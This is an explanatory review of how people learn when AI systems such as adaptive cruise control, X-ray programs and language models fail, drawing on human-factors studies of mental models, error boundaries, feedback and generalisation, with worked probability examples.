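# How users learn when an AI system fails: observed cases and summaries of edge cases in driving and healthcare

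## What a user needs to know about an AI system's failures

Many AI systems leave the final decision to a person. A car keeps its own speed and distance while a driver watches the road, or a program reads an X-ray and a doctor signs the report. The person must decide each time whether to rely on the system or on their own judgement, and their combined performance depends on how well the person can tell when the system is wrong. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) and computer science have examined how users acquire this ability and why they often lack it.

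Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, but does not steer. *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety* (Gaspar, Carney and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator experiment in which participants used ACC to follow a car at 65 mph, with a set speed of 70 mph. The car ahead moved to the left lane and revealed a slow motorcycle. The researchers had programmed the simulated ACC to ignore the motorcycle, because real systems cannot always detect small vehicles, and the participant's car sped up towards it.

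A motorcycle is even harder to detect when it is away from the middle of the lane. Audi explained in its manual for the 2008 A8 that a motorcycle to one side can be outside the area the radar covers. Kia's *Limitations of Smart Cruise Control*, part of a current owner's manual, still lists narrow vehicles and vehicles driving to one side among the things the sensor cannot detect. It is less certain how far to one side a rider must be before this matters. Westerband (2018), in *Adaptive Cruise Control & Motorcycle Recognition*, tested six cars for the Dutch vehicle authority and found that their adaptive cruise control detected motorcycles worse than cars once the rider was more than 1.20 metres from the centreline, but he ran too few repetitions for the result to be statistically reliable. According to RevZilla's *Motorcycle organizations call for scrutiny improvement of driver assist systems*,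 riders typically keep to the left or right wheel track because fluids and debris are more likely in the middle.

The driver needed to know that adaptive cruise control may not detect a narrow vehicle near the edge of the lane, and that the car may then accelerate rather than just fail to brake. A driver who knows this can prepare to brake on seeing a motorcycle. Knowing only that the system is imperfect is of little use, because that applies equally to every vehicle on the road.

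In a hypothetical clinical case, a program that reads chest X-rays marks an image as clear, although it shows a small nodule partly hidden behind the heart, where the program often misses nodules. A doctor who knows only that the program is usually right has no more reason to recheck this image than any other. Knowing that the program misses hidden nodules is not quite enough either, because the doctor does not yet know that this image contains one. The doctor needs to know to check the area behind the heart whenever the program reports a clear image, since that report is visible before any error is known. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) cites studies in which clinicians who saw incorrect AI predictions made more errors than average.

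### Mental models and error boundaries

A *mental model* is a user's picture of what a system does, when it succeeds and when it fails. Gaspar and colleagues also include knowledge of the system's current state. A driver who knows that adaptive cruise control (ACC) can miss motorcycles may still believe it is on when it has switched itself off. In its *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025), a test of driver assistance in heavy traffic, AAA therefore asked manufacturers for more obvious alerts when a feature deactivates.

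A user's mental model of a system's failures is a model of its *error boundary*, the line between the cases the system gets right and the cases it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines the error boundary as a function f. For each case x and the system's output h(x), f is true if the output is correct and false if it is not. In its simplest form, the user's mental model m is a similar function, which is true for the cases in which the user expects the system to be right. The error boundary is easy to confuse with the decision boundary, which separates the cases a system labels one way (high risk, say) from those it labels another (low risk), whether or not the labels are correct.

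Bansal and colleagues give a hypothetical example from medicine. A system that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital makes errors on older patients with high blood pressure and younger patients with low blood pressure. A doctor who has noticed only the errors on older patients knows only half of the system's error boundary. If she concludes that the system is bad with older patients in general, she will also wrongly expect errors on older patients who don't have high blood pressure, while still overlooking the errors on younger patients with low blood pressure.

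In this definition, the mental model works on x′, the features of the case that the user can see, which may not be the features the system uses. A doctor may know that a patient does not take his tablets, which the records omit, while the system may have test results that the doctor has not read. Two patients who look alike to her can then differ in the system's data, so its errors will seem random to her. Users can learn to predict failures only from features they can see, and even then they learn a simple boundary between the system's successes and failures more easily than a complicated one.

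An *edge case* is a situation at or beyond the limits of what a system can handle. Edge cases can be common, although the term suggests they are rare. In *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality*, Pradhan, Roberts and colleagues (2023) distinguish routine edge cases for adaptive cruise control (ACC), such as fog or a line of slow traffic, from rare ones, such as a vehicle ahead that straddles two lanes. They classified the situations using their own expert judgment because they lacked crash data from which to estimate frequencies. AAA found that the systems in its 2025 test frequently encountered situations that required the driver to intervene.

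A *failure pattern* is a group of cases that share a feature the user can recognise in time to act, and on which the system fails more often than it does elsewhere. The system need not fail every time. For example, "motorcycles near the edge of the lane" is a failure pattern, and a single encounter with such a motorcycle is an edge case that belongs to it.

To *override* a system is to reject its output, or take back control, and act on one's own judgement. A user whose mental model does not match the error boundary may accept the system's output when it is wrong (*overreliance*) or reject it when it is right (*underreliance*). Both terms describe how a person responds to a given output, so the same doctor can over-rely on the program for one image and under-rely on it for the next.

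### Why trust and overall accuracy are not enough

People who prepare users often aim for the right level of trust, which is a general attitude towards a system. A mental model, by contrast, lets a user predict what the system will do in a particular case. Pradhan and colleagues measured both in drivers using adaptive cruise control (ACC). For trust, drivers answered twelve questions about their attitude to the system. For the mental model, they rated 54 statements about what ACC does and does not do, such as the false statement that it can steer the car, and gave their confidence in each answer. Among the study's sixteen novices, those who had met rare edge cases knew more about ACC but trusted it less. The size of the effect is uncertain with so small a sample, but the result shows why a trust score cannot replace a test of knowledge. For example, a driver can lose trust in ACC after a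 fright without learning when to expect another.

Overall accuracy, even when carefully measured, is an average, so it doesn't show where the errors lie. RevZilla reports a test of forward collision warning, a feature related to ACC, in which cars passed 95% of trials with a stopped car ahead and 32% of trials with a stopped motorcycle. A single pass rate for all the trials would depend mostly on how many used motorcycles. In their experiments, Cabrera and colleagues told participants that an AI system was 90% accurate, but drew ten of the thirty cases from two groups on which it did significantly worse. Someone who knew only that figure would trust the system as much on those ten cases as on the rest. Bansal and colleagues found that equally accurate systems can produce different results when people work with them, because users learn some error boundaries better than others.

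### When to accept and when to override

If a wrong acceptance and a wrong override are equally harmful, the user should accept the system's output when p, the chance that the system is right in this case, is greater than h, the chance that their own judgement is right. The user needs to estimate p for each case, because a user who substitutes the system's overall accuracy will make the same choice every time.

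In an invented example, an AI system is right 98% of the time on 90% of cases and 50% of the time on the other 10%. The person who works with it is right 85% of the time in both groups. The table shows the *team accuracy* for 1,000 such cases, which is the share of final decisions that are right when the person decides with the system's help. The first row shows the person deciding without the system.

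| What the person does | Errors in the 900 strong cases | Errors in the 100 weak cases | Share of decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 135 | 15 | 85.0% |
| Always accepts | 18 | 50 | 93.2% |
| Overrides only in the weak tenth | 18 | 15 | 96.7% |
| Overrides in a wrong tenth | 31 | 50 | 91.9% |

On average the system is more accurate than the person, 93.2% to 85%, so someone who knew only these two figures would accept its answer every time. Overriding it in the weak tenth of cases cuts the errors by about half, from 68 to 33. The last row shows a user who knows that the system has a weak spot but is wrong about where it is. This user overrides 100 of the strong cases, where the system would have done better, and accepts its answers in the weak ones. The result is 81 errors, compared with 68 for a user who knows nothing about weak spots and always accepts.

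A user who distrusts the system in general and overrides one case in ten at random is right about 92.4% of the time, compared with 93.2% for always accepting. But an imperfect mental model of where the system fails can still help. Each override in a weak case raises the chance of a right decision by 35 percentage points (from 50% to 85%), and each override in a strong case lowers it by 13 (from 98% to 85%). Overriding therefore improves overall accuracy as long as more than about 27% of the overrides fall in the tenth of cases where the system is weak.

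The example assumes that the person's judgement is equally good everywhere. In practice, people may also do badly on the cases the system gets wrong. A nodule behind the heart is hard for anyone to see, and if the doctor is also right only half the time in the tenth of cases where the system is weak, overriding it there gains nothing. Cabrera and colleagues likewise found that warning people about a group on which the system was weak helped only to the extent that they could correct the output once they knew it was wrong. A user therefore needs some idea of their own error boundary as well as the system's.

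A wrong acceptance and a wrong override are seldom equally bad. Let A be the loss from a wrong acceptance and B the loss from a wrong override. The expected loss is (1 − p) × A from accepting and (1 − h) × B from overriding, so the user should accept when (1 − p) × A is smaller. When A equals B, this is the earlier rule. If a wrong acceptance is three times as bad as a wrong override, a person who is right in 85% of cases should accept only when p is above 95%. If a wrong override is three times as bad, p only needs to be above 55%. If a wrong acceptance is ten times as bad, the threshold rises to 98.5%, and the person in the invented example should override in every case, including the strong cases.

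In a game designed by Bansal and colleagues, participants either accepted an AI system's advice or pressed a button that supplied the right answer but paid nothing. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice lost 16. If p is the probability that the advice is correct, accepting it makes money on average when 4p is greater than 16(1 − p), which means p must be above 80%. If the loss had been 4 cents, the threshold would have been 50%.

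For a driver using ACC, braking unnecessarily is usually a minor inconvenience, while failing to brake for a motorcycle may kill someone. The driver therefore needs to be almost certain that ACC will detect the motorcycle before relying on it, and braking when ACC would probably have detected it is not a mistake. A doctor using an X-ray program may reasonably require more certainty before accepting a clear result than before accepting a reported nodule, because wrongly accepting a clear result means missing disease, while wrongly accepting a nodule means an unnecessary scan. Nobody calculates these thresholds while driving or reading X-rays, and users don't need to if they know roughly in which cases the system performs worse than they do and which mistake is more harmful.

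### Where a mental model comes from

Gaspar and colleagues, reviewing earlier research on drivers, report that users' mental models of a system often form mainly through use, and that even experienced users may not understand all of its limits. One reason is that a driver who has never come up behind a motorcycle with ACC on has had no chance to learn what happens. Users also learn from experience only when they find out the outcome. The driver feels the car accelerate, but a doctor who accepts a wrong "clear" may not find out it was wrong unless the patient returns.

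Cases from colleagues, news reports and accident investigations can fill some of these gaps. In May 2016, a Tesla Model S using its "Autopilot" feature drove into a tractor-trailer that was crossing a highway in Florida, and the driver died. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, recounts the official findings that the system could not identify the crossing truck and that its design permitted the driver's overreliance by letting him disengage from driving for long periods. A Tesla owner who read about the crash at the time could have added a specific expectation about crossing vehicles to their mental model of Autopilot, or only come to trust it less. The cases that reach the news are also the serious ones, so they are a poor guide to how often a system fails or to its more common failures.

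The remaining source is a description from someone who has tested the system. Testing is necessary because a system that has learned from data may not behave as its developers intended, and Cabrera and colleagues point out that even the developers have to discover how it behaves. A description can inform users before their first failure and can cover cases they would meet once in ten years, but only if the testers thought to look for them. Users also have to read it, and Pradhan and colleagues cite a 2002 study in which 40% of drivers had not read any of the owner's manual and the rest had read only part of it. Kia's manual lists the motorcycle case and more than forty other circumstances in which cruise control may behave unexpectedly, including curved roads and driving near a highway.

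## How many cases it takes to learn where a system fails

A user who learns from experience has to see a system fail before learning where it fails. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, independently of other uses. The chance of no failures in n uses is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a system that fails once per 1,000 uses, 0.999^300 is about 0.74, so only about 26% of users have seen a failure after 300 uses. The table gives this share for other failure rates.

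| Failure rate | After 30 uses | After 300 uses | After 3,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% |

If a system fails on average once in 1,000 uses, no user can estimate that rate accurately from 300 uses of their own. Out of 1,000 such users, about 741 will have seen no failure, 222 will have seen one and 37 will have seen more than one. Even a single failure in 300 uses suggests a rate more than three times the true one, so each user's estimate is either much too low or much too high. If the same users pooled their records, they would have about 300 failures in 300,000 uses, which is enough for a good estimate.

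The formula also assumes that everyone faces the same risk on every use. But a driver whose commute includes a bend where adaptive cruise control (ACC) loses track of the car ahead may see that failure every morning, while a driver on a straight road never does.

### What a record without failures means

Surgeons face a similar problem when an operation has gone well every time so far. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a simple formula, the *rule of three*. If an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is greater than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. This limit is the failure rate p at which the chance of no failures in n cases is 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, the solution is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

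After 300 uses without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but if it were above 1%, fewer than one user in twenty would have got this far without a failure. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 uses without a failure.

Only relevant cases count towards n. A driver might have used ACC on 300 trips without trouble but come up behind only six motorcycles near the edge of the lane, all of which the system detected. Here n is 6, which is too small for the rule of three, and the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 39% on the miss rate. An ACC system that misses more than a third of such motorcycles could still have detected all six.

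### Learning odds from experience and from description

Few people do this calculation, and experiments on risky choice suggest that people tend to neglect rare events they have not experienced. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students in Israel a series of choices between two gambles. Half read a description of the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two buttons, one for each gamble, and each click drew a random outcome from that gamble. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money.

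One of the six problems resembles the choice between checking an AI system's output and accepting it. The students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned them by clicking. In the clicking group, all twelve students who had seen the large loss less often than its odds implied took the gamble, as did six of the other thirteen.

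Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average, always in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight. Small samples were one cause. The students clicked a median of 15 times per problem, and in a problem with a 10% chance of winning 32 points, 18 of the 25 students who sampled never saw the win. Recent outcomes also counted for more than earlier ones. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted only 59%, which suggests a failure may lose influence as successes accumulate after it.

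Each problem had only 25 students in each group, and researchers disputed the cause of the difference. As Barron and Ursino (2013) recount in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that sampling error caused it. On this view, the students judged sensibly from the outcomes they saw, but small samples usually contain too few rare events.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) tested this with more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The average gap was 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure, much smaller than in the 2004 experiment. Participants who could stop when they liked drew a median of 20 outcomes, and in 36% of trials they missed at least one possible outcome. Wulff and colleagues concluded that sampling error was the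 largest cause of the gap. There were other causes too, because a gap remained in trials where the frequencies people saw were within a tenth of the true probabilities.

The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain and the other risky, and much smaller when both were risky. The 20-point figure is probably more relevant to AI systems, because checking their output usually takes a small but certain amount of effort, while accepting it unchecked carries a small risk of a large loss. But the participants were choosing between abstract gambles, without the expectations and instructions that drivers and doctors have.

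Small samples can also make a decision look easier than it is. In the trials Wulff and colleagues analysed, the average payoffs people had experienced from the two options differed by about 40%, compared with 19% for the options as described. Similarly, a driver who has had twenty faultless trips with ACC may see its convenience but no drawbacks.

### From noticing failures to locating them

One failure shows that a system is imperfect, but to find a pattern, a user needs several failures with something in common and successes to compare them with. Suppose 1 in 100 uses involves a certain kind of case, and the system fails on 1 in 10 of those cases and never on any others. Its overall failure rate is then 1 in 1,000. After 300 uses, 26% of users have seen at least one failure, but only about 4% have seen at least two. A user needs about 690 uses for an even chance of seeing one failure and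 about 1,680 for an even chance of seeing two.

A single failure also fits many explanations. If ACC misses a motorcycle near the edge of the lane, on a bend, at dusk and in the rain, the failure could depend on the vehicle's narrowness, its position, the bend, the light, the weather or any combination of these five features. That gives the driver 31 possible explanations.

Bansal and colleagues studied how people narrow down such possibilities in the game described earlier. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice lost 16 and overriding the advice earned nothing. Players recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, decided which objects on an imaginary assembly line were defective. An AI system called Marvin recommended an answer for each object, and players saw the result of their decision after every one. The researchers had generated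 the right answers at random, so players could not learn to spot defects themselves and could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

In one version, Marvin was wrong whenever the object was a small circle. One player accepted wrong advice about a small red circle and then began to override Marvin on small red circles. She then lost money on small blue circles and learned to override Marvin on those too. She made one more mistake on a small red circle before she treated all small circles alike. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45.

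In principle, four well-chosen cases would have been enough. If the system fails on a small red circle, there are seven possible explanations, because the cause could be any one of the three features, any two together, or all three. A success on a large red circle rules out the explanations that don't involve size, and a success on a small red square rules out those that don't involve shape. The system must then fail either on all small circles or only on small red ones, and a failure on a small blue circle shows that it fails on all of them. But users of real systems can't choose which cases they see, and they have to remember the helpful successes as well as the failures.

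Bansal and colleagues then varied the error boundary. Players scored higher when Marvin's errors were limited to one combination of features, such as red squares, than when they covered two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores generally fell as the number of visible features rose, because players had more possible patterns to consider. But for a given number of visible features, scores rose when the error pattern combined more features, which the researchers attribute to the errors being more specific.

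Players found it harder to learn when Marvin failed if its errors were partly random, especially if it also made errors outside the pattern. In three conditions, Marvin was wrong on 100%, 85% or 70% of objects inside the pattern and always right outside it. In these conditions, the share of players who made the best choice rose over time and reached 100%, but the 70% condition had more rounds in which Marvin was right and fewer than half of the players trusted it. In a fourth condition, Marvin was wrong on 85% of objects inside the pattern and 15% outside it, and the share who made the best choice stayed close to 50%.

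The payoffs may explain part of that last result. When Marvin was right on 85% of objects outside the pattern, accepting its advice on them earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent per object, compared with 4 cents when it was always right on them. Players who overrode everything therefore gave up little and had less reason to look for the pattern.

Each condition had 25 players, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying. This probably also removed some people who tried but failed to learn, so the graphs may overstate how well people learn. The experiment provides better evidence for comparing how hard different error boundaries are to learn than for estimating how many cases a user needs.

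### Learning when every answer is revealed

People can learn quickly if failures are common and a single visible sign marks them. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI system's guess about which colour had the most dots, along with its stated confidence. They judged whether the guess was right and immediately found out. The AI was wrong half the time, and because the colours had equal numbers of dots, only the confidence score could help participants judge.

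When high confidence meant that the AI was probably right, participants' accuracy rose from 62% in the first ten of fifty trials to 86% in the last ten. They did about as well when the confidence scores were consistently too high or too low. For another group, the researchers reversed the scores so that the AI was more often right when it reported low confidence. This group's accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of its participants were still right in at most 60% of the last twenty trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. Many people evidently found it hard to stop expecting confident answers to be right.

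Fifty trials of this task included about 25 failures. A system that fails once per 1,000 uses would produce that many in about 25,000 uses.

Feedback does not always change what people say they expect. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI help with grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, participants learned whether the AI had been right and rated how likely it was to be right in future. They left their rating unchanged in 67.3% of the 7,200 trials. When they did change it, the average change was nearly as large as the one given by a statistical benchmark. They were more likely to change it when the result was further from what they had expected.

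People who leave their rating unchanged after seeing a case may still have learned from it. If someone expects the AI to be right 80% of the time, as firmly as if they had already seen ten cases, the same type of benchmark says one success should raise the estimate to about 82% and one failure should lower it to about 73%. Leaving the rating at 80% is therefore nearly correct after a success, but not after a failure. Biswas and colleagues add that people may round their answers or not report small changes. People also rated the AI's general accuracy on a task, so even a well-adjusted rating would not show that they knew where the errors were.

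Stall Catchers is an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research by watching clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and deciding whether the blood is flowing or stalled. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 58 players a simulated assistant that was right on 75% of clips. The players judged 40 clips with the assistant and saw the right answer after each, then judged another 40 with it but weren't told the answers. Depending on the group, the assistant's ten errors in each set were split evenly between flowing and stalled vessels or fell mostly on one kind. At the end, the researchers asked the players which kind the assistant had made more errors on.

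| Assistant's actual errors in each set of 40 | Players who said "more on stalled" | Players who said "equal" | Players who said "more on flowing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 on stalled, 5 on flowing | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| 9 on stalled, 1 on flowing | 4 | 11 | 2 |
| 1 on stalled, 9 on flowing | 1 | 10 | 5 |

"Equal" was the most common answer in every group, although it was correct in only one. In the two groups with uneven errors, nine of the 33 players who answered chose correctly. Asked whether they knew what types of errors the assistant was making, 72% of players disagreed or were unsure.

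A player who had kept a tally during the first 40 clips would have had good evidence that one kind of error was more likely than the other, because a split of nine to one or more extreme would occur only about 2% of the time if both were equally likely. But players also had to make their own judgements, and they were asked the question only after another 40 clips without answers, by which time some may have forgotten what they had noticed. Bansal and colleagues suggest giving users a scratchpad that records and summarises a system's errors, which might let users cope with a more complicated error boundary.

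The assistant still raised average accuracy, from 66% when players worked alone to 73%, slightly below the assistant's own 75%. Players rejected about two thirds of its wrong recommendations when most of its errors were false reports of a stall, but only about half when it mostly missed stalls. Working alone, they had recognised 75% of flowing vessels and only 57% of stalled ones, so they could spot many of the false reports themselves without knowing that the assistant tended to make this mistake.

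### When the user never finds out

Outside experiments, users often get *selective feedback*, meaning they learn the outcomes of only some cases, and their own decisions partly determine which ones. For example, a doctor who accepts an AI's wrong "clear" and hears nothing more about the patient will remember the case as a success.

The system in the earlier invented example makes 68 errors in 1,000 cases. Suppose a user accepts every output but checks a random 100 of the 1,000 and finds about 7 errors. If she counts only the checked cases, she estimates a failure rate of about 7%, close to the true 6.8%. Her estimate falls to about 0.7%, a tenth of the true rate, if she counts the 900 unchecked outputs as successes.

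When some failures are hidden, users also take longer to see their first one. If only one failure in ten is visible, a system that fails once per 1,000 uses has one visible failure per 10,000 uses, and the share of users who have seen a failure after 300 uses falls from 26% to 3%.

The outcomes users learn about may mislead them about the system's error boundary. When an X-ray program reports a nodule, a further scan may show that there was none, but a clear report is usually not followed by a scan. The doctor therefore hears about false alarms more often than missed nodules, and may conclude that the program is too cautious. Overriding a system can also hide outcomes. A driver who always brakes before ACC can react to a motorcycle never finds out whether ACC would have slowed the car, and so can't tell whether distrusting it is justified.

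The Stall Catchers study gives indirect evidence of what happens when feedback stops. Players rated the assistant's performance at 2.45 out of 5 after the clips with answers and 3.32 after the clips without them, although its accuracy had not changed. Inkpen and colleagues had no comparison group that continued to see the answers, so the rating may have risen because players got used to the assistant. Biswas and colleagues cite work by Lu and Yin, who found that people with limited feedback fall back on rules of thumb that can make them rely on an AI too much or too little.

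Late feedback creates a different problem, because the user has to work out which earlier decision led to the result. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) examines this in a game by comparing players' decisions with a reference sequence of AI suggestions. Not all players saw that sequence, which weakens the evidence of bias. The study also does not establish whether longer experience would help.

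A user can avoid the distortions of selective feedback by checking a random sample of outputs, including those that look right. But by the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 10% after about 30 checks without an error.

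## How people generalise from one observed failure

A driver whose adaptive cruise control (ACC) has just missed a motorcycle has to predict how it will respond to the next vehicle. She can't wait for more failures to narrow down the 31 possible explanations. Suppose she noticed that the motorcycle was narrow but paid no attention to the rain. She decides that the radar has trouble with small objects, and from then on she brakes early for bicycles and scooters. She has picked out one feature, blamed it for the failure and generalised to other objects that share it.

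A driver whose adaptive cruise control (ACC) fails to respond to a bicycle in the rain can draw the wrong lesson in several ways. If the rain caused the failure but she blames the bicycle, she will brake for bicycles on dry days and still rely on ACC in a downpour. If she thinks she pressed the wrong button, she will learn nothing about the radar. Even if she identifies the right cause, she has to judge by eye which situations are similar, and two vehicles that look alike to her may reflect radar quite differently.

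A doctor who sees an X-ray program miss a large nodule in plain view can't safely generalise from that failure as they would from a colleague's. A colleague who missed it would probably be a poor reader of X-rays and would miss small nodules too. But the program may have failed because of something that would never trouble a doctor, such as an unusual scanner setting, and may still be very good at finding small nodules.

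### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this habit *human projection*. In their model, the user believes that a system has a single level of ability, θ, and that each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Failure on an easy task is therefore strong evidence of low ability, because an able system would almost never fail it. Failure on a hard task is weaker evidence, because even an able system often fails hard tasks.

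In an invented example, a user thinks a system is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong system succeeds on 98% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and a weak system on 80% and 20%. The table shows how much one result should change the user's belief.

| What the user sees | Chance that the system is strong | Expected success on another hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 40% |
| It fails an easy task | 9% | 24% |
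| It fails a hard task | 33% | 33% |
| It succeeds on an easy task | 55% | 42% |
| It succeeds on a hard task | 75% | 50% |

This reasoning is sound if the user knows which tasks are hard for the system. The projection lies in how the user judges that:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

The user correctly judges how hard a task is for the AI when λ is 0, and assumes that whatever is hard for people is hard for the AI when λ is 1. If the "easy" task in the table was hard for the AI, the user should have lowered the estimate to 33% but lowered it to 24%.

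A user who thinks in terms of a single ability will also struggle to learn an error boundary. Dreyfuss and Raux consider a firm that can give an AI system two kinds of task, one easy for people and one hard. They show that a firm that projects fully will never settle on using the AI for only one kind, even when that would be best. If the AI outperforms people on the tasks the firm has tried, the firm concludes that the AI is more able than people and gives it the rest as well. If the AI does worse, the firm stops using it and so never sees results that could correct its low opinion.

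### Experiments with maths problems

To test the model, Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school test. They measured human difficulty as the share of adults who got a problem wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of the problems correctly and failed roughly a fifth at every level of human difficulty. That score is out of date, but the experiment only required an AI whose failures did not depend on human difficulty.

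In the main experiment, 911 people each tried ten problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. Their estimates fell from about 90% for the easiest problems to about 65% for the hardest. They overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems, where people are probably least inclined to check, and underestimated it on hard ones. A separate group of 222 people made the same estimates about a random person, and theirs fell about twice as steeply.

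About 800 participants then estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving one hard problem, saw whether it had solved a different one, and gave a new estimate. As the model predicts, they lowered their estimates more after a failure on an easy problem. The effect was modest. The failed problems had an average human difficulty of 9% in the easy group and 77% in the hard group, and the fitted slope implies a gap of about 5 percentage points between the two groups' estimates. Difficulty mattered more after successes, where the equivalent gap was about 13 points.

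Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may also generalise directly between similar problems. Participants always had to make predictions about a hard problem, so a failure on another hard problem would have seemed more relevant. This would partly offset the extra weight of a failure on an easy problem.

A smaller experiment in August 2024 tested whether projection persists with practice. For each of 60 problems, participants chose whether a person or an AI would answer it, then saw the result. People solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school problems, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the high-school problems. Fifty-nine participants saw the AI presented as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other 58 saw it described as a black box.

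At the end, 34% of those who worked with Morgan chose the AI for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of those who worked with the black box. In the Morgan group, 55% chose the best policy, compared with 73% in the black box group. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black box also made participants less likely to choose the AI for both kinds of problem, but no more likely to choose the best policy. Those participants had apparently misjudged which problems people found hard, so the researchers labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample.

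More than half of the participants found the best policy even with Morgan, so real users project less completely than the firm in the theory. But the participants had an advantage over users of real systems, because the researchers had sorted the problems into two colour-coded kinds and the AI failed a third of the time, which gave each participant plenty of failures to learn from.

### Parents and a chatbot's mistakes

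Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey compares a parent's question with a stock of prepared questions and displays the answer to the closest match. People have checked all the answers, so its typical mistake is to give a good answer to a different question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install one or recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

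The researchers selected five pairs of unhelpful answers from about 2,200 real conversations. Parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless but judged one a much more reasonable misunderstanding than the other. In July and August 2024, the researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents three helpful answers followed by two unhelpful ones. Half saw the reasonable mistakes and half saw the unreasonable ones.

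Belief in the chatbot's accuracy fell 80% further after the unreasonable mistakes than after the reasonable ones, and trust fell 75% further. The parents then chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen unreasonable mistakes, 39% chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) used it, so the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in choices.

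Dewey gave the baby food answer because it was the closest match it could find, and most of its answers are useful. The parents reacted as they might have to a human adviser who confused car seats with baby food. They could not know how Dewey chose its answers and had only five results to judge from, so the strangeness of a mistake was one of the few clues they had.

### Which tasks people connect

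Tasks can seem related in ways other than difficulty. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measures the connections people make between all kinds of questions. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these examples, using questions from 79 tasks ranging from law to arithmetic. The *human generalisation function* is their term for the rule that links what people see to what they then expect.

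For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. A correct answer about a television comedy, for instance, has no obvious connection to arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a program to find pairs that were more likely to change people's minds and used more of those. Their best program used the text of both questions and the first result to predict whether people would change their estimate. Given one pair that had changed people's minds and one that had not, it ranked them correctly 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a simple rule based only on whether the first answer was right.

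The program also predicted that failures would change people's minds more often than successes would, with average probabilities of 46% and 32%. In one example, people who see a model answer a basic question about colour correctly have little reason to expect it to succeed at advanced chemistry, but if they see it get the colour question wrong, they are likely to expect it to fail at chemistry too. Dreyfuss and Raux describe the same pattern.

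Generalising in this way can make a more capable system less reliable in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. A user who tries both may use the first only for arithmetic but trust the second with all of mathematics. If the user then has equal numbers of questions of the three kinds, the first model is right every time it is used, and the second only two thirds of the time.

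To see whether this happens with real systems, the researchers scored eight language models on how well people's expectations matched what each model got right and wrong. They estimated those expectations with their program and did not observe people using the models. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the highest score, at 0.569. They then weighted wrong answers 99 times as heavily as right ones, to represent a user who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure that it is right. With this weighting, GPT-4 had the lowest score, 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the highest, 0.392.

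The scores behind that reversal, at the 99% threshold, differ by little more than 0.01 and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions. With such heavy weights, a model's score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted it on questions it went on to get wrong. Scores between 0.38 and 0.39 mean that people still gave each model, on average, a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. Because the score is an average over a model's errors, making fewer errors does not improve it. The result is therefore good evidence that people could not tell where GPT-4 would fail, but weaker evidence that it would have done more harm than a smaller model.

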